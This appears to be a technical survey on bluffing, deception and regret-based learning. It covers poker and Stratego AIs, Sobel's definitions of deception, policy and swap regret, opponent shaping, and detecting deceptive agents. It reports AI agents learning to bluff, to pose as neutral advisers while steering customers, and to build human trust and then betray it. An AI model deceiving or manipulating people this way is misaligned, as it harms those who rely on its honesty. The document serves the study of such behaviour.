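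However, private information doesn't always make bluffing worthwhile. Kuhn also solved the game for other bet sizes, and when the bet is twice the ante, nobody bluffs and the game is worth 0. Suppose the second player holds a 1 after his opponent passes. She is equally likely to hold a 2 or a 3. Even if she always folds a 2 to a bluff, he gains only two antes when she does (he wins hers and keeps his own). She always calls with a 3, and he then loses his bet of two antes, so he can at best break even.

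### Secrets that last many rounds

In poker, players get new cards after each hand. When the same secret matters round after round, every action that uses it may also reveal it. The game theorists Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler worked out how much such a secret is worth. In their model, chance permanently sets one of two states, with probability p for state A and 1 − p for state B. One player learns the state. The two then play a zero-sum game repeatedly, with payoffs that depend on the state. Both see each other's actions, but the uninformed player doesn't see the payoffs as they accumulate.

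Let u(p) be what the informed player could guarantee per round if she ignored her information and behaved identically in both states. This is the non-revealing value. Aumann and Maschler proved that in a long game, the most she can guarantee per round is the concave envelope of u, the lowest concave curve that never falls below it:

Cav u(p) = the largest value of λ · u(p₁) + (1 − λ) · u(p₂), where λ · p₁ + (1 − λ) · p₂ = p

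She reaches this value by revealing a chosen amount of information. If she picks an early action with different probabilities in the two states, her opponent's estimate moves from p to either p₁ or p₂. He knows her policy, so his estimates must average to p. She then behaves the same way in both states and earns u at his new estimate. The envelope is the best average she can get by splitting his estimate like this. If u is concave, she gains nothing by splitting it.

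In a long game, the informed player's best strategy can be to reveal nothing. Suppose she chooses Top or Bottom and her opponent chooses Left or Right. In state A she wins 1 if the choices are Top and Left, and in state B she wins 1 if they are Bottom and Right. Otherwise she gets 0. If she ignores the state, the average game has the value u(p) = p(1 − p), where p is the probability of state A. This is ¼ at p = ½, and because the curve is concave, ¼ per round is also the most she can guarantee in the long run. If she always played Top in state A and Bottom in state B, he would recognise the state from her first move and hold her to 0 from then on. That policy wins ½ on average in a single-round game, so ignoring her knowledge is optimal only because the game is long.

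Now suppose that she loses 1 in the cases where she previously won 1. Her best strategy is then to reveal the state completely. If she hides it, her value per round is u(p) = −p(1 − p), which is −¼ at p = ½. This function equals 0 at p = 0 and p = 1, so its concave envelope is 0 everywhere. She achieves 0 by always playing Bottom in state A and Top in state B. Her first move tells him the state, but he can't use it to hurt her.

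A third game falls between these two. He now has three choices, and her payoffs are:

| State and her choice | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, Top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| A, Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| B, Top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| B, Bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Let p be ½. If she reveals nothing, he plays Right and she averages 0. If she reveals the state, he plays Middle in A and Left in B, and she again averages 0. Suppose instead that she chooses once between Top and Bottom and plays that choice in every round, picking Top with probability ¾ in state A and ¼ in state B. When he sees Top, he puts the probability of A at ¾. Left then gives her an average of 3, Middle gives 1, and Right gives ¾ · 2 − ¼ · 2 = 1, so she averages at least 1 per round whatever he plays. The same holds, with the states reversed, when he sees Bottom. This is her best policy, and it earns more than revealing nothing or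 revealing the state, though its signal points to the wrong state a quarter of the time.

All three policies come from the same worst-case rule, so concealment and misdirection do not always help against an adversary, even when interests conflict completely and one side has a secret. Whether they help depends on what the opponent could do with the information.

### Whether a bluff is a deception

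Deception requires a false belief, and it isn't obvious that an optimal bluff creates one. In twelve typical hands of the one-bet game, the bettor bets with six winners and three losers, and checks with the other three losers. A caller who sees a bet correctly thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the bettor has a winner, since six of the nine bets are made with winners. But on each of the three bluffs, he gives only a one-third chance to the truth, which is that the bettor has a loser.

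Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, an article that defines such terms for strategic settings, counts this as deception. He separates it from lying:

- A message is a lie if it has an accepted meaning and that meaning is false in the state the sender observes.
- A message is deceptive if the sender could have sent another message that would have left the receiver's beliefs closer to the truth.

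In the second definition, "closer" has an exact sense. Write μ(· | m) for the receiver's beliefs after message m. Then m is deceptive if there is another available message n, after which the receiver gives the true state some probability, such that:

μ(· | m) = k · μ(· | n) + (1 − k) · ρ

Here k is at least 0 and less than 1, and ρ is a set of beliefs that gives the true state no probability. In the one-bet game, if the bettor had checked, the caller would have known that the hand was a loser. After a bluff, he thinks it is a loser with probability ⅓ and a winner with probability ⅔. So k is ⅓, ρ is certainty that the hand is a winner, and the bluff is deceptive. It isn't a lie, because a bet has no accepted meaning in words. Sobel observes that in two-player zero-sum games, an informed player who randomises in equilibrium is nearly always bluffing in this sense.

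He also reports an opposing view from Navin Kartik, Marco Ottaviani and Francesco Squintani, who define deception as inducing false beliefs through communication and exploiting them. They consider such beliefs "clearly incompatible with traditional equilibrium analysis". For them, a belief is false only if it conflicts with the prior information and the strategies that people actually use. The caller's belief doesn't, so on this view no one has deceived him.

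A model by David Ettinger and Philippe Jehiel, which Sobel also describes, illustrates deception when the receiver's probabilities are wrong. Two players meet twice. The first is equally likely to be a simple type, who always plays Up, or a rational one. The rational type also plays Up in the first round, so that move reveals nothing about his type. But the second player has learned how people behave without distinguishing between the rounds, so he knows only that rational players choose Up half the time overall. When he sees Up, he raises his estimate of the probability that he is facing the simple type from 1/2 to 2/3 and prepares for Up again. The rational player then switches to Down and takes the largest payoff in the game.

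The disagreement is about whether deception concerns the bettor's general policy or her particular hand. A caller who knows the bluffing rate isn't wrong about her policy, but he is often wrong about her hand. Under the definition this report has used from the start, deception concerns the particular hand. When the caller folds to a bluff, he acts as he would if he knew she had a winning hand, and he would have called if he had known she didn't. This happens once in every eight hands, since a quarter of hands are bluffs and he folds to half of those.

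Still, the opposing view is right that a deceiver can do more harm to someone who doesn't know its policy. A caller who knows how often the bettor bluffs can hold her to 0.75. A caller who wrongly believes she never bluffs will always fold, and if the bettor notices this, she can take 1. The equilibrium results apply to people who know how often the agent misleads them. Someone who meets an unfamiliar learner lacks that knowledge and the protection it gives.

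Sobel's distinction also matters for agents that can talk. Suppose that before a zero-sum game one player announces "I am going to play Up", and the announcement has no direct effect on payoffs. In equilibrium the listener ignores her, so even if she is lying, she deceives nobody. In pure conflict, therefore, players mislead each other through actions that affect payoffs, such as bets, and talk has no effect unless some listeners are credulous. Vincent Crawford studied a population in which some speakers are always honest and some listeners take words literally. Sobel explains that strategic speakers in this population can gain by lying.

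Lies can also survive when interests conflict only partly and the listener can check. In a model by Kristóf Madarász that Sobel works through, a sender knows whether the state is good or bad. She earns B for reporting that it is good, but incurs a penalty P, larger than B, if the state is bad and the receiver audits her. Audits cost the receiver something. If she never lied, he would have no reason to audit, and a lie would then earn B at no risk. So in equilibrium she sometimes reports a bad state as good, and he audits "good" reports with probability B/P, which makes her indifferent between lying and telling the truth. If B is 1 and P is 4, he audits a quarter of them. A larger penalty lets him audit less often, but it doesn't eliminate the lies. The game isn't zero-sum, so this isn't a result about maximin, but the logic is the same as in poker, because lying would carry no risk if everyone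 took honesty for granted. The game also resembles the position of the supervisor with the installation log more closely than poker does.

### How self-play arrives at bluffing

In small games a theorist can calculate the bluffing rate. For larger ones, researchers used an algorithm called counterfactual regret minimisation, which discovers bluffs without any instruction to bluff. It needs the rules and the payoffs, and it plays both sides. Call everything a player can see at a decision, meaning her own cards and the bets so far, a situation s. The algorithm repeats these steps:

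1. It calculates what each available action would have earned in s against the other side's current policy, weighted by how often chance and the other side lead there.
2. It subtracts what the current policy earned in s and adds the difference to a running total, the regret for that action.
3. In the next round, it chooses each action with a probability proportional to its regret, and ignores actions whose regret is negative.

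In symbols, the regret for action a after T rounds is:

R_T(s, a) = Σ over t from 1 to T of [v_t(s, a) − v_t(s)]

Here v_t is the weighted value in round t. It is "counterfactual" because it includes actions the player didn't take and assumes she was trying to reach s.

Suppose that in the one-bet game the bettor starts out honest and the caller always folds. With a losing hand, the bettor wins 0 by checking but would have won 1 by betting, so her regret for not betting builds up and she begins to bluff. The caller's weighted advantage from calling over folding is q − ½, so once she bluffs with more than half her losing hands, he begins to regret folding and calls more often. When he calls more than half the time, bluffs lose money and she bluffs less. The two policies may keep shifting in response to each other, but the average bluffing and calling rates over all rounds each approach one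 half. In any two-player zero-sum game, once both players' average regret is near zero, their average policies are close to an equilibrium.

The premise that a learner finds what works holds here, but the conditions favor the learner. The algorithm can calculate what an untried bluff would have earned because it has access to both sides' policies. A learner that sees only the results of the actions it took has much less to learn from.

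The poker programs Cepheus, Libratus and Pluribus are all based on this method. In 2015, researchers at the University of Alberta presented Cepheus, which essentially solved two-player Texas hold 'em with fixed bet sizes. Even a perfect counter-strategy would win from it less than a thousandth of the standard forced bet per game. Libratus later beat top professionals at the two-player game without fixed bet sizes, and Pluribus beat top professionals in games with several players. *AI Deception* lists Pluribus among systems that have learned to deceive, and describes a hand in which it didn't have the best cards but bet so much that the professionals folded.

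These methods suited poker partly because the game has relatively little hidden information. A Texas hold 'em player can hold only 1,326 different hands. In Stratego, a board wargame, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ possible ways. DeepMind's program DeepNash made progress on Stratego in 2022, but at the 2023 world championship it lost to most of the highest-ranked players it faced.

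*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, now the strongest Stratego program, which was trained from scratch for less than $8,000. Its neural network learned by playing about 163 million games against itself and shifting probability towards decisions that led to wins, rather than by counterfactual regret minimisation. With hidden information, such training tends to cycle between strategies, as the bettor and caller do. To damp the cycles, the researchers rewarded randomness strongly at first and less later, and made the network's updates smaller over time. When they reduced that reward too quickly, play became predictable and often easy to exploit.

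Ataraxos won 15, drew 4 and lost 1 of its 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player ever. Niemeijer knew that the program wouldn't adapt to him, and he had three weeks to look for weaknesses. This approximates playing against an opponent who knows the policy, although Niemeijer had to infer it from play.

Players who studied Ataraxos's games found its pieces unusually hard to identify from the way they moved. They also thought it used some bluffs less often than people do, and used others that people consider far too risky. These are impressions, not measured bluffing rates, but they fit the theory, in which the right frequency depends on the payoffs and needn't match human habit. Ataraxos has a separate network that estimates the opponent's hidden pieces, but no separate component for modeling what the opponent believes about Ataraxos's pieces. So an agent can apparently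 learn to bluff well without an explicit model of its opponent's beliefs.

Another test concerns the difference between safe play and exploitation. Before each move, Ataraxos runs a search that simulates possible continuations and adjusts its policy, with a penalty for moving far from what it learned in training. Sokota and colleagues measured playing strength with Elo ratings, where higher is better. The trained network alone scored 2095, and adding the search raised this to 2218. Without the penalty, the score fell to 1733. The search had overfitted to quirks of the program's own network, which it uses to simulate the opponent, and other opponents didn't share those quirks.

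Playing well with hidden information may not even need this much care in training. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) used ordinary self-play to train an agent for a real-time strategy game where players don't have full information. The reward depended only on winning or losing, so it favoured honesty or misdirection only insofar as either helped the agent win. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the agent beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

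Sokota and colleagues also applied their techniques to Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their teammates' cards but not their own, and give each other limited hints to earn a shared score. With three players, their program averaged 24.86 points out of a possible 25. The rules require hints to be true, so the game doesn't test whether the program would lie. But players can choose which true hints to give and draw conclusions from each other's choices, and because they share a score, training favours hints that teammates can interpret correctly. The same general method that learned to make Stratego pieces hard to identify also learned to cooperate under hidden information when the players' interests were the same.

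## What learners with regret guarantees can discover about their influence

Unlike the algorithms that learned to bluff in poker, a learner that deals with real people can't calculate what reward an untried action would have brought, so it has to learn from the results of its own actions whether honesty or deceit works better. Researchers in online learning use several measures of regret to study problems like this.

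### External regret and multiplicative weights

In each round t, a learner picks an action aₜ and receives a payoff between 0 and 1. The payoff may depend on its earlier actions too, so call it uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ). External regret is how much better the best fixed action would have done against the moves the adversary actually made:

External regret = maxₐ Σₜ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, a) − Σₜ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)

A "no-regret" learner still makes mistakes, but its average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

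Multiplicative weights is a simple algorithm with this property. It keeps a running total hᵢ of what each action i would have earned so far, and chooses action i with probability:

pᵢ = exp(η · hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(η · hⱼ)

The step size η controls how strongly the learner favours actions that have done well. Suppose there are two actions, A and B, and η is 0.5. Both actions' total rewards start at 0, so the learner picks each half the time. If A would have given a reward of 1 in the first round and B a reward of 0.2, the weights become exp(0.5) ≈ 1.65 and exp(0.1) ≈ 1.11, and the probability of A rises to 1.65/2.75, or about 60%. If the next rewards are 0 for A and 1 for B, the totals become 1 and 1.2, and the probability of A falls to about 47.5%.

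With N actions and a suitable step size, the algorithm's external regret after T rounds is at most proportional to √(T log N). *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) also uses this standard bound. It is a worst-case guarantee because it holds for every possible sequence of payoffs. If the number of rounds grows a hundredfold, the guaranteed average regret per round falls to a tenth.

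A learner that sees only the payoff of the action it took needs a variant called EXP3, which estimates the other payoffs. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) cites a regret bound of √(7Tk log k) for k actions over T rounds. For two actions and 10,000 rounds, this is about 312, or 0.03 per round.

### A benchmark that leaves out influence

External regret is a sensible measure when the adversary is oblivious, meaning its moves don't depend on what the learner has done. For example, a farmer's decision each morning whether to water the crops doesn't change the weather, so the benchmark is what the farmer would actually have earned by always watering or never watering.

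An adaptive adversary's moves may depend on the learner's past actions. The benchmark then describes an impossible situation in which the adversary reacts to the actions the learner really took while the learner secretly plays a different one. Arora and colleagues point out that a learner can exploit this. Suppose that after a certain action, the adversary always makes every available action as bad as possible in the next round. A learner that repeats this action does terribly, but its regret hardly grows, because each repetition ensures that no alternative would do better in the next round.

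An adviser who offends a client every morning is in this position. The client ignores his advice, so he earns nothing whether it is honest or dishonest, and he has no external regret about either choice.

A small example shows how far the measure can lead a learner astray. There are two actions, X and Y, and the payoff depends on the current action and the one before it:

| Previous action | X now | Y now |
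|---|---|---|
| X | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Y | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Y earns more than X in the current round whatever the learner did last, by 0.4 after X and by 0.1 after Y. Each time the learner plays X, its regret for not having played Y grows by at least 0.1. Its total regret can grow more slowly than the number of rounds only if the share of rounds in which it plays X shrinks toward zero. So every learner with low external regret ends up playing Y nearly always and earning about 0.2 per round, although always playing X would have earned it 0.6.

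Using Y occasionally doesn't help either. Switching from X to Y for one round gains 0.4 in that round, but the next X yields 0.1 instead of 0.6, so the switch loses 0.1 overall.

### Policy regret

Arora and colleagues proposed a measure that counts how the adversary would have reacted. Policy regret compares the learner's earnings with what it would have earned by playing the best fixed action from the start:

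Policy regret = maxₐ Σₜ uₜ(a, …, a) − Σₜ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)

Against an oblivious adversary, policy regret equals external regret. In the example, a learner that always plays Y has no external regret but a policy regret of about 0.4 per round. A learner with low policy regret has to earn close to 0.6 per round, which it can do only by playing X nearly all the time.

Now suppose that X is an honest report, Y is a false one, and the listener trusts the learner only if its last report was honest. Lying yields a reward of 1.0 when the listener is trusting and 0.2 when the listener is suspicious. The learner with low external regret ends up lying habitually to a listener who doesn't believe it, because it ignores how honesty builds trust. The learner that takes its influence on the listener into account learns to report honestly.

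The same numbers can also describe deception. Let X be posing as a neutral adviser while steering a customer towards modest purchases, and let Y be pushing the most expensive product. Pushing works well on a customer who has just dealt with the seemingly neutral adviser, and badly on one who has just been pushed. The learner with low external regret ends up pushing the most expensive product, and customers distrust it. The learner with low policy regret keeps posing as a neutral adviser for as long as the game lasts.

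The payoffs are the same whether a learner earns trust through honest behaviour or through behaviour that only resembles it. A learner that discovers its influence will do whatever earns trust, so its honesty depends on which kind of behaviour the people it deals with trust.

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves that low policy regret and low external regret can be incompatible. In its example, the learner earns ½ for repeating an action it has just played twice, 1 for switching after two identical actions, and 0 whenever its last two actions differed. Playing one action throughout earns the most possible, so its policy regret is low, but its external regret is about ½ per round. A learner can keep external regret low only by earning close to zero.

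### First impressions

Low policy regret isn't always possible. Arora and colleagues proved that for any learner, some adaptive adversary makes its policy regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The proof takes only a few steps:

1. Choose an action y that the learner plays in the first round with some positive probability p.
2. Let the adversary pay 0 in every later round if the first action was y, and 1 in every later round if it was anything else.
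3. The learner then loses everything after the first round with probability p, so its expected shortfall is p(T − 1).
4. A learner that had played some other action throughout would have lost nothing, so the policy regret is at least p(T − 1).

With two actions, the adversary can choose y so that p is at least one half. The learner's external regret is zero, because after the first round every action gives the same reward.

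This adversary is like someone who forms an opinion in the first minute and never changes it. The learner sees what happens after the opening it chose, but never finds out what would have happened after a different one. The theorem covers every kind of learner, including infra-Bayesian agents, so no theory can guarantee that a general learner with only one chance will discover whether honesty or deceit makes a better first impression.

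An adversary can also defeat a particular algorithm by predicting its choices. Suppose the adversary can reproduce EXP3's calculations and sets each action's loss to the probability that EXP3 is about to choose it. EXP3 drifts towards choosing all actions equally, and with two actions it then loses ½ per round. Playing any single action throughout would have lost almost nothing per round in the long run.

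### Learning by holding a course

The situation improves if the adversary has limited memory. An adversary has memory m if its reaction depends only on the learner's current action and the m actions before it. The table for X and Y describes an adversary with a memory of one.

Arora and colleagues showed how to convert an ordinary no-regret algorithm into one with low policy regret against such adversaries. They divide the rounds into batches, each longer than m. The algorithm picks one action per batch, the learner repeats it until the batch ends, and the algorithm receives only the average payoff, as if the batch had been a single round.

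In the example, with batches of ten rounds, X averages 0.60 after a batch of X and 0.55 after a batch of Y, because the earlier lies reduce the payoff only in the first round. Y averages 0.28 after a batch of X and 0.20 after a batch of Y. X now has the higher average whichever came before, so an algorithm that considers only external regret over batches settles on X. Batches of three rounds are long enough for this.

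If the original algorithm's regret over J rounds is at most R(J), and each batch has τ rounds, the policy regret is at most:

τ · R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

The original algorithm makes T/τ choices, each lasting τ rounds, which gives the first term. In the first m rounds of each batch, the adversary may still be reacting to the previous one, which affects Tm/τ rounds in total. The last term covers an unfinished batch at the end. Longer batches reduce the number of affected rounds but give the algorithm fewer choices to learn from. When R grows like the square root of the number of rounds, the best τ is proportional to the cube root of T, and policy regret then grows like T^(2/3). Ofer Dekel and others later proved that no algorithm can improve on this rate in general.

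A learner therefore discovers its influence slowly. For two actions, a memory of one and a million rounds, the formulas give batches of about 47 rounds and a guaranteed average policy regret of roughly 0.043, compared with 0.003 for EXP3's external regret. The learner also has to lie for whole batches to find out how people respond to sustained lying, and it may do so several times before it concludes that honesty earns more reward.

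### Opponents who respond to whole policies

In most interactions, the situation changes with what people do, so a learner has to choose a policy for many situations instead of a single repeated action. A Markov game represents this with a set of states, where both players' actions affect the payoffs and the next state. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) studies policy regret in Markov games that repeat in episodes, with an opponent who responds to the learner's recent policies.

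Bounded memory is no longer enough. If the opponent's way of responding can change between episodes, the number of episodes the learner needs may grow exponentially with episode length. Even if the opponent's way of responding never changes, the learner may have to try every policy. With ten states, ten steps and two actions, there are 2¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, or about 10³⁰. The opponent may react completely differently to two nearly identical policies, so the learner can't learn about one by trying the other. Seeing the opponent's strategy after each episode doesn't help, because the learner still doesn't know how the opponent would have responded to a different policy.

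Nguyen-Tang and Arora therefore assume that the opponent is consistent, meaning that if two policies agree about what to do in a certain state at a certain step, the opponent responds to both in the same way there. In the example, the learner then has about 200 responses to estimate instead of 10³⁰, and policy regret grows only like √T. They consider the assumption natural for an opponent with interests of its own, since responding arbitrarily wouldn't serve those interests. But their algorithms still have to search an exponentially large set of policies, so the result concerns how much experience a learner needs and leaves open how much computing.

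Real learners also can't see everything that matters, including much of what other people know and do. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) extends the √T rate to this case and proves a matching lower bound. The algorithm chooses the policy that looks best under the most favourable model consistent with its data. It follows that policy for a stretch of episodes, stopping early if the data contradict the model.

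The result assumes that what the learner observes over a few steps reveals how the world works, and that a small change in its policy changes the opponent's response only slightly. A client who trusts an adviser whose policy is never to lie, but withdraws all trust if the policy allows the slightest chance of a lie, violates the second assumption. The theory does allow for an opponent who never completely forgets, as long as the influence of old episodes fades geometrically. Most people's grudges are probably closer to this than to the permanent first impression in the impossibility proof.

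Nothing in either paper favours honesty. Nguyen-Tang and Arora note that if the opponent responds in its own best interest, the benchmark in policy regret becomes the Stackelberg value, which is the payoff a player gets by publicly committing to the best strategy and letting the other respond. A learner that approaches this benchmark has learned to lead people, and the outcomes may be good or bad.

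### How others can steer a no-regret learner

A learner of this kind can also be the one that follows. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, asked how well someone can do against a learner with low external regret. They call this other player the optimiser. Let V be the optimiser's Stackelberg value per round. As long as each of the learner's actions is the uniquely best response to some behaviour by the optimiser, they proved that:

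- the optimiser can always get an average as close to V as it likes;
- it can't do better than V in the long run if the payoffs always add up to the same constant, or if the learner has only two actions;
- in some games where the learner has three actions, it can do better than V against a large class of common algorithms.

The optimiser can get V without trickery by playing its Stackelberg strategy in every round, adjusted slightly so that the response it wants is strictly the learner's best. The learner's regret grows each time it responds differently, so a learner with low regret rarely does so.

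Getting more than V involves misleading the learner. The vulnerable algorithms are mean-based, meaning they hardly ever choose an action whose total payoff so far is well below another's. Multiplicative weights and EXP3 are both mean-based. Deng and colleagues illustrate the problem with the game below, where each cell gives the optimiser's payoff and then the learner's. The learner's payoff of 0.01 stands for a small number that shrinks as the game gets longer.

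| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimiser does best when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. But if it commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, and the optimiser gets −2. If it commits to playing Bottom at most half the time, it averages at most 0 whichever column the learner picks. Its Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

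Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the learner always takes the action with the highest total so far, which is roughly what mean-based algorithms do. The optimiser plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. The learner's totals develop like this:

| After round | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | −500 | 0 |
| 505 | 0 | −495 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −495 | 0 | 0 |

In the first half, the learner plays Left and the optimiser gets nothing. Five rounds into the second half, Left no longer has the highest total, and the learner switches to Right. Middle is now the best response and gives the learner 1 every round, but its total is so far behind that it doesn't catch up until the game ends. The learner plays Right for about 495 rounds, and the optimiser gets 2 in each of them. The optimiser averages about 0.99 per round over the whole game, compared with the 0 it would have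 got by committing openly.

The learner earned 5 from Left in the first half, then lost 5 before it switched, so it finished with 0. No fixed action would have earned more than 0, so it has no external regret. Someone exploited the learner even though its worst-case guarantee held throughout.

The optimiser manipulated the learner by creating a long history that made the learner's best option look hopeless, then profiting from the learner's reliance on that history. It never sent a message, and every payoff in the learner's record was real.

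### A stronger kind of regret

A different measure reveals what went wrong. Swap regret is how much more the learner could have earned by replacing each of its actions, wherever it played that action, with some other fixed action:

Swap regret = max over π of Σₜ [uₜ(π(aₜ)) − uₜ(aₜ)]

Here uₜ(a) is what action a would have earned in round t, and π is a rule such as "whenever you played Right, play Middle instead". In the game above, that rule would have earned the learner an extra 495, so the learner's swap regret was large even though its external regret was zero.

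Deng and colleagues proved that an optimiser can't do better than V in the long run against a learner with low swap regret. If the learner keeps playing Right, then Right must be close to the best response to the optimiser's average behaviour over those rounds, so the optimiser could have got about as much by openly committing to that behaviour. With only two actions, low external regret already implies low swap regret, which is why the trick needs three.

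Mansour and colleagues proved the converse. If an algorithm has swap regret R on some sequence of payoffs, there is a game in which the optimiser earns R/2 more than its total Stackelberg value. An algorithm is therefore safe from this kind of exploitation exactly when its swap regret is low. Low swap regret isn't very hard to achieve, since known algorithms keep it at most proportional to √(TN log N) with N actions.

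The protection is harder to get when the learner has private information, such as a buyer's knowledge of what an item is worth to her. Mansour and colleagues found games where an optimiser can still exploit a learner that runs a separate low-swap-regret algorithm for each possible valuation. They defined a stronger measure, polytope swap regret, and keeping it low does cap the optimiser's earnings. Their algorithm for doing this takes time that grows exponentially with the number of possible valuations, and they suspect that no algorithm can avoid this.

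A learner with low external regret is safe in a game of pure conflict, because the optimiser can't get more than V in the long run. But it can be exploited when the players' interests partly overlap, as they usually do in dealings with people. Low swap regret protects the learner whether or not the other player is hostile, and doesn't require the learner to mislead anyone.

### The difficulty of planning the exploitation

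The difficulty of planning an exploit doesn't always protect a learner. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis, 2024) found that in zero-sum games, an optimiser can efficiently compute its best strategy against a continuously updating version of multiplicative weights. That strategy is to play the same mixture of actions throughout. The gain is small, at most log(m)/η above the game's ordinary value over the whole interaction, where m is the learner's number of actions and η is its learning rate.

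Planning how to exploit a learner gets harder when the players' interests partly overlap. Assos and colleagues proved that, against a learner that always plays whatever would have done best so far, no efficient method can come arbitrarily close to the best possible exploitation in every game unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. Their proof applies to short games where the best and next-best outcomes differ by a single point, so an optimiser might still come close enough for practical purposes.

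Later work removed that possibility. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) report in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* that Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman showed in 2025 that even getting within a fixed loss per round of the optimum is hard against multiplicative weights. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis extended this to essentially all mean-based learners whose updates follow a known, deterministic rule, and to optimisers that may mix their actions. In their construction, the optimiser "activates" points in a network and later "harvests" them for reward, but some of the learner's actions limit the reward if the optimiser has activated points that are connected to each other. Planning well is then as hard as finding a large set of points with no connections between them. In zero-sum games, by contrast, they found that an optimiser that plays its best response to the learner's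 current probabilities ends up within the learner's regret bound of the optimum.

This hardness protects the learner only weakly, because it rules out only a method that finds nearly the best plan in every game, including games built to be difficult. An exploiter usually needs just a profitable plan in one game, and the plan that beat the three-action learner had two steps. Choosing a learning rule with low swap regret is far safer than relying on the exploiter to run out of computing power.

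The optimiser has to plan over many rounds, though. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues call an algorithm stable if changing a few of the opponent's recent moves barely changes what the algorithm does. Multiplicative weights and EXP3 are both stable. They proved that when two stable no-regret learners play each other, each also has low policy regret, provided the comparison changes only that learner's last few moves. So neither would gain much from a brief change of behaviour. This is compatible with Deng and colleagues' result, because their optimiser spends half the game preparing.

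### Learners built to use their influence

The algorithms discussed so far discover their influence by trial. Opponent-shaping algorithms are instead designed to calculate how an agent's behaviour will change what the other agent learns, and to take this into account when updating the agent's policy. The best-known method is LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018.

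Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define the two agents' policies, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected rewards. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ in whatever direction increases V₁(θ₁, θ₂), as if θ₂ were fixed. A LOLA learner assumes that the other agent is about to improve its own policy by a step Δθ₂, and increases this instead:

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = β · ∂V₂/∂θ₂

Since Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, the learner can see how its own policy steers the other agent's next step.

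The payoffs for X and Y show what difference this makes. Suppose an adviser is honest with probability h, and a listener trusts it with probability t. The adviser gets 0.6 for honesty and 1.0 for lying if the listener trusts it, and 0.1 and 0.2 if not. The listener gains ½ by trusting an honest report and loses ½ by trusting a lie, so V₂ = t(h − ½), and the listener's trust changes by β(h − ½), where β is how fast the listener learns. Suppose h and t both start at one half. If trust stayed fixed, more honesty would change the adviser's payoff at a rate of −0.25, so an ordinary learner becomes less honest. But honesty increases trust at the rate β, and trust increases the adviser's payoff at a rate of 0.65. A LOLA adviser takes both effects into account, for a total of −0.25 + 0.65β, so it becomes more honest if the listener learns fast enough that β is above about 0.38.

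Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game where each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Ordinary learners mostly settled on mutual betrayal, while pairs of LOLA learners learned to answer cooperation with cooperation. The original method requires the other agent's parameters and second derivatives, which take a lot of computation. A newer method, Advantage Alignment, avoids both requirements by using estimates of how much each action benefits each player.

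When one side is much better at shaping than the other, the outcome depends on the stronger side's goal. Amir Dezfouli, Richard Nock and Peter Dayan (2020) trained agents to influence simulated people modelled on human players, then tested the agents on real people. In a game about trust, an agent rewarded for its own earnings learned to build trust and then betray it, while an agent rewarded for fairness guided people towards equal outcomes.

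### Noticing a deceiver one cannot understand

Shaping suggests an arms race in which each agent tries to model the other more deeply. In *ℵ-IPOMDP*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) study agents that model one another to a limited depth. An agent at depth 0 assumes that others follow simple rules. An agent at depth 1 models others as depth-0 agents that hold beliefs about it, and so on. No agent can accurately model one that reasons more deeply than itself, so a deeper agent can mislead a shallower one without being understood.

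Their example is an ultimatum game with twelve rounds. In each round, a sender offers a receiver a share of one unit of money, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver accepts, they split the money as offered, and if it refuses, neither gets anything. The receiver, at depth 0, believes that the sender either makes random offers or wants to keep as much as possible. It refuses low offers from a selfish sender to push later ones up, but accepts any offer from a random sender because refusing wouldn't raise later offers.

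A depth-1 sender exploits this by pretending to be random. It opens with a fairly generous offer, which a selfish sender would be very unlikely to make. Once the receiver concludes that the offers are random, the sender cuts them sharply. A random sender is as likely to offer a tenth as a half, so no single low offer looks suspicious, and the receiver continues to accept. On average the sender keeps 40% to 70% more than the receiver expects, depending on how selfish the sender is.

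The receiver can use Alon and colleagues' defence without understanding the trick. It compares the behaviour it observes with what its best explanation predicts. A random sender could make one low offer, but the chance that it would make eleven in a row of 0.2 or less is (3/11)¹¹, which is less than one in a million. Once the mismatch is large enough, the receiver concludes that it faces a sender its model doesn't cover, stops acting on its beliefs about the sender, and switches to a policy meant to deter exploitation through a credible threat. In the ultimatum game, it can threaten to refuse offers, in which case the sender would lose its share too.

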